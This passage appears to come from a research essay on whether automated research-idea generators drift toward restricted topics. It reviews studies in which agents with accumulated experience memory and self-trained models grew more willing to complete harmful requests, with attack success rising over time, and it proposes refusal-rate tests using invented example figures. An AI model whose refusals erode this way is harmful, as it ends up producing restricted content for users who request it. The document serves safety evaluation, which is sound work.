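The padding made little difference, so the content of the experience must explain most of the rise. In the household setting, Zhao and colleagues tested the agents every 20 steps. Attack success rose sharply at first and then stayed high, and no model returned to its original level. Safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. Retrieving more entries at a time also made the agents less safe, even though each entry was harmless.

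The agents' behaviour changed while they went on doing chores and browsing the web, so tracking the subjects they worked on would not have shown the change. They did not seek out harmful tasks, because the testers supplied the harmful requests. The studies therefore provide evidence that a system may become more willing to work on a restricted topic that comes up, but no evidence that it will choose one.

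An idea archive could have the same effect on its generator. Zhao and colleagues attribute the problem to experience that contains many examples of how to complete a task and hardly any of when to stop. An archive is just as one-sided because it holds only accepted ideas, so a prompt that lists 50 of them shows the model no refusals. The effect may be weaker, though, because a finished proposal about soil chemistry, for example, isn't a set of instructions for completing a task.

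A tester could use existing methods to check whether the archive's contents change how often a model refuses. The tester would add the archives from generation 1 and generation 100 to the same borderline research requests, pad the shorter prompt to equal length, and compare the refusal rates. If refusals are less frequent with the later archive, adding some refused requests to the prompt might restore them. Zhao and colleagues found that stored refusals reduced unsafe behaviour in their agents, although the agents then also refused harmless requests.

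Self-training, in which a model updates its own parameters, produced a different pattern. Shao and colleagues tracked two models through 200 steps of training on coding tasks the models had made up, and the models' safety declined gradually. A system that retrains its generator on the archive could therefore keep getting less safe for longer than one that only adds ideas to a prompt, so it would need testing throughout the run.

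### Close to home but across a boundary

The evidence for convergence comes from research ideas, texts, programs and debates. Much of it suggests that a system that starts from a harmless subject and asks for novelty only through written instructions will probably stay near that subject or settle into its model's habits. The evidence for loosening is narrower. It comes from agents given harmful requests and from proposals with ordinary constraints, and it doesn't show which subjects a search moves toward.

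The two findings are compatible, because whether a system crosses the boundary depends more on how close the boundary is than on how far the system moves. A small step, such as the new method in the example about drug resistance, can cross the boundary while hardly changing the distance from the starting papers. Convergence could make matters worse, because a search that settles on a subject next to the boundary will keep generating ideas there.

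These invented figures illustrate how the starting point and the drop in refusals combine. In 10,000 attempts, the generator reaches a restricted idea once if it starts from a distant subject and 200 times if it starts from a neighbouring one. It refuses to write 90% of these ideas at first and 50% later.

| Starting subject | Restricted ideas it arrives at | Written when it refuses 90% | Written when it refuses 50% |
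|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the boundary | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Next to the boundary | 200 | 20 | 100 |

The rate rises fivefold in both rows, even though the ideas have not moved. When the ideas start next to the boundary, the restricted share rises from about 0.2% to 1.0%, which a study could detect with about 1,500 independent ideas per group. When they start far from the boundary, a study would need almost 300,000 per group to detect the increase.

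The usual comparison run would not reveal this rise if it keeps the archive in its prompt, because it also becomes less likely to refuse and the difference between the two runs stays near zero. Adding a third run with the single-pass generator, which has no archive, would show the gap. Testers who can run only one study should include this third run and start the study from permitted subjects close to the boundary. They would learn how the system behaves near the boundary, but not how often it would get there from other starting points.
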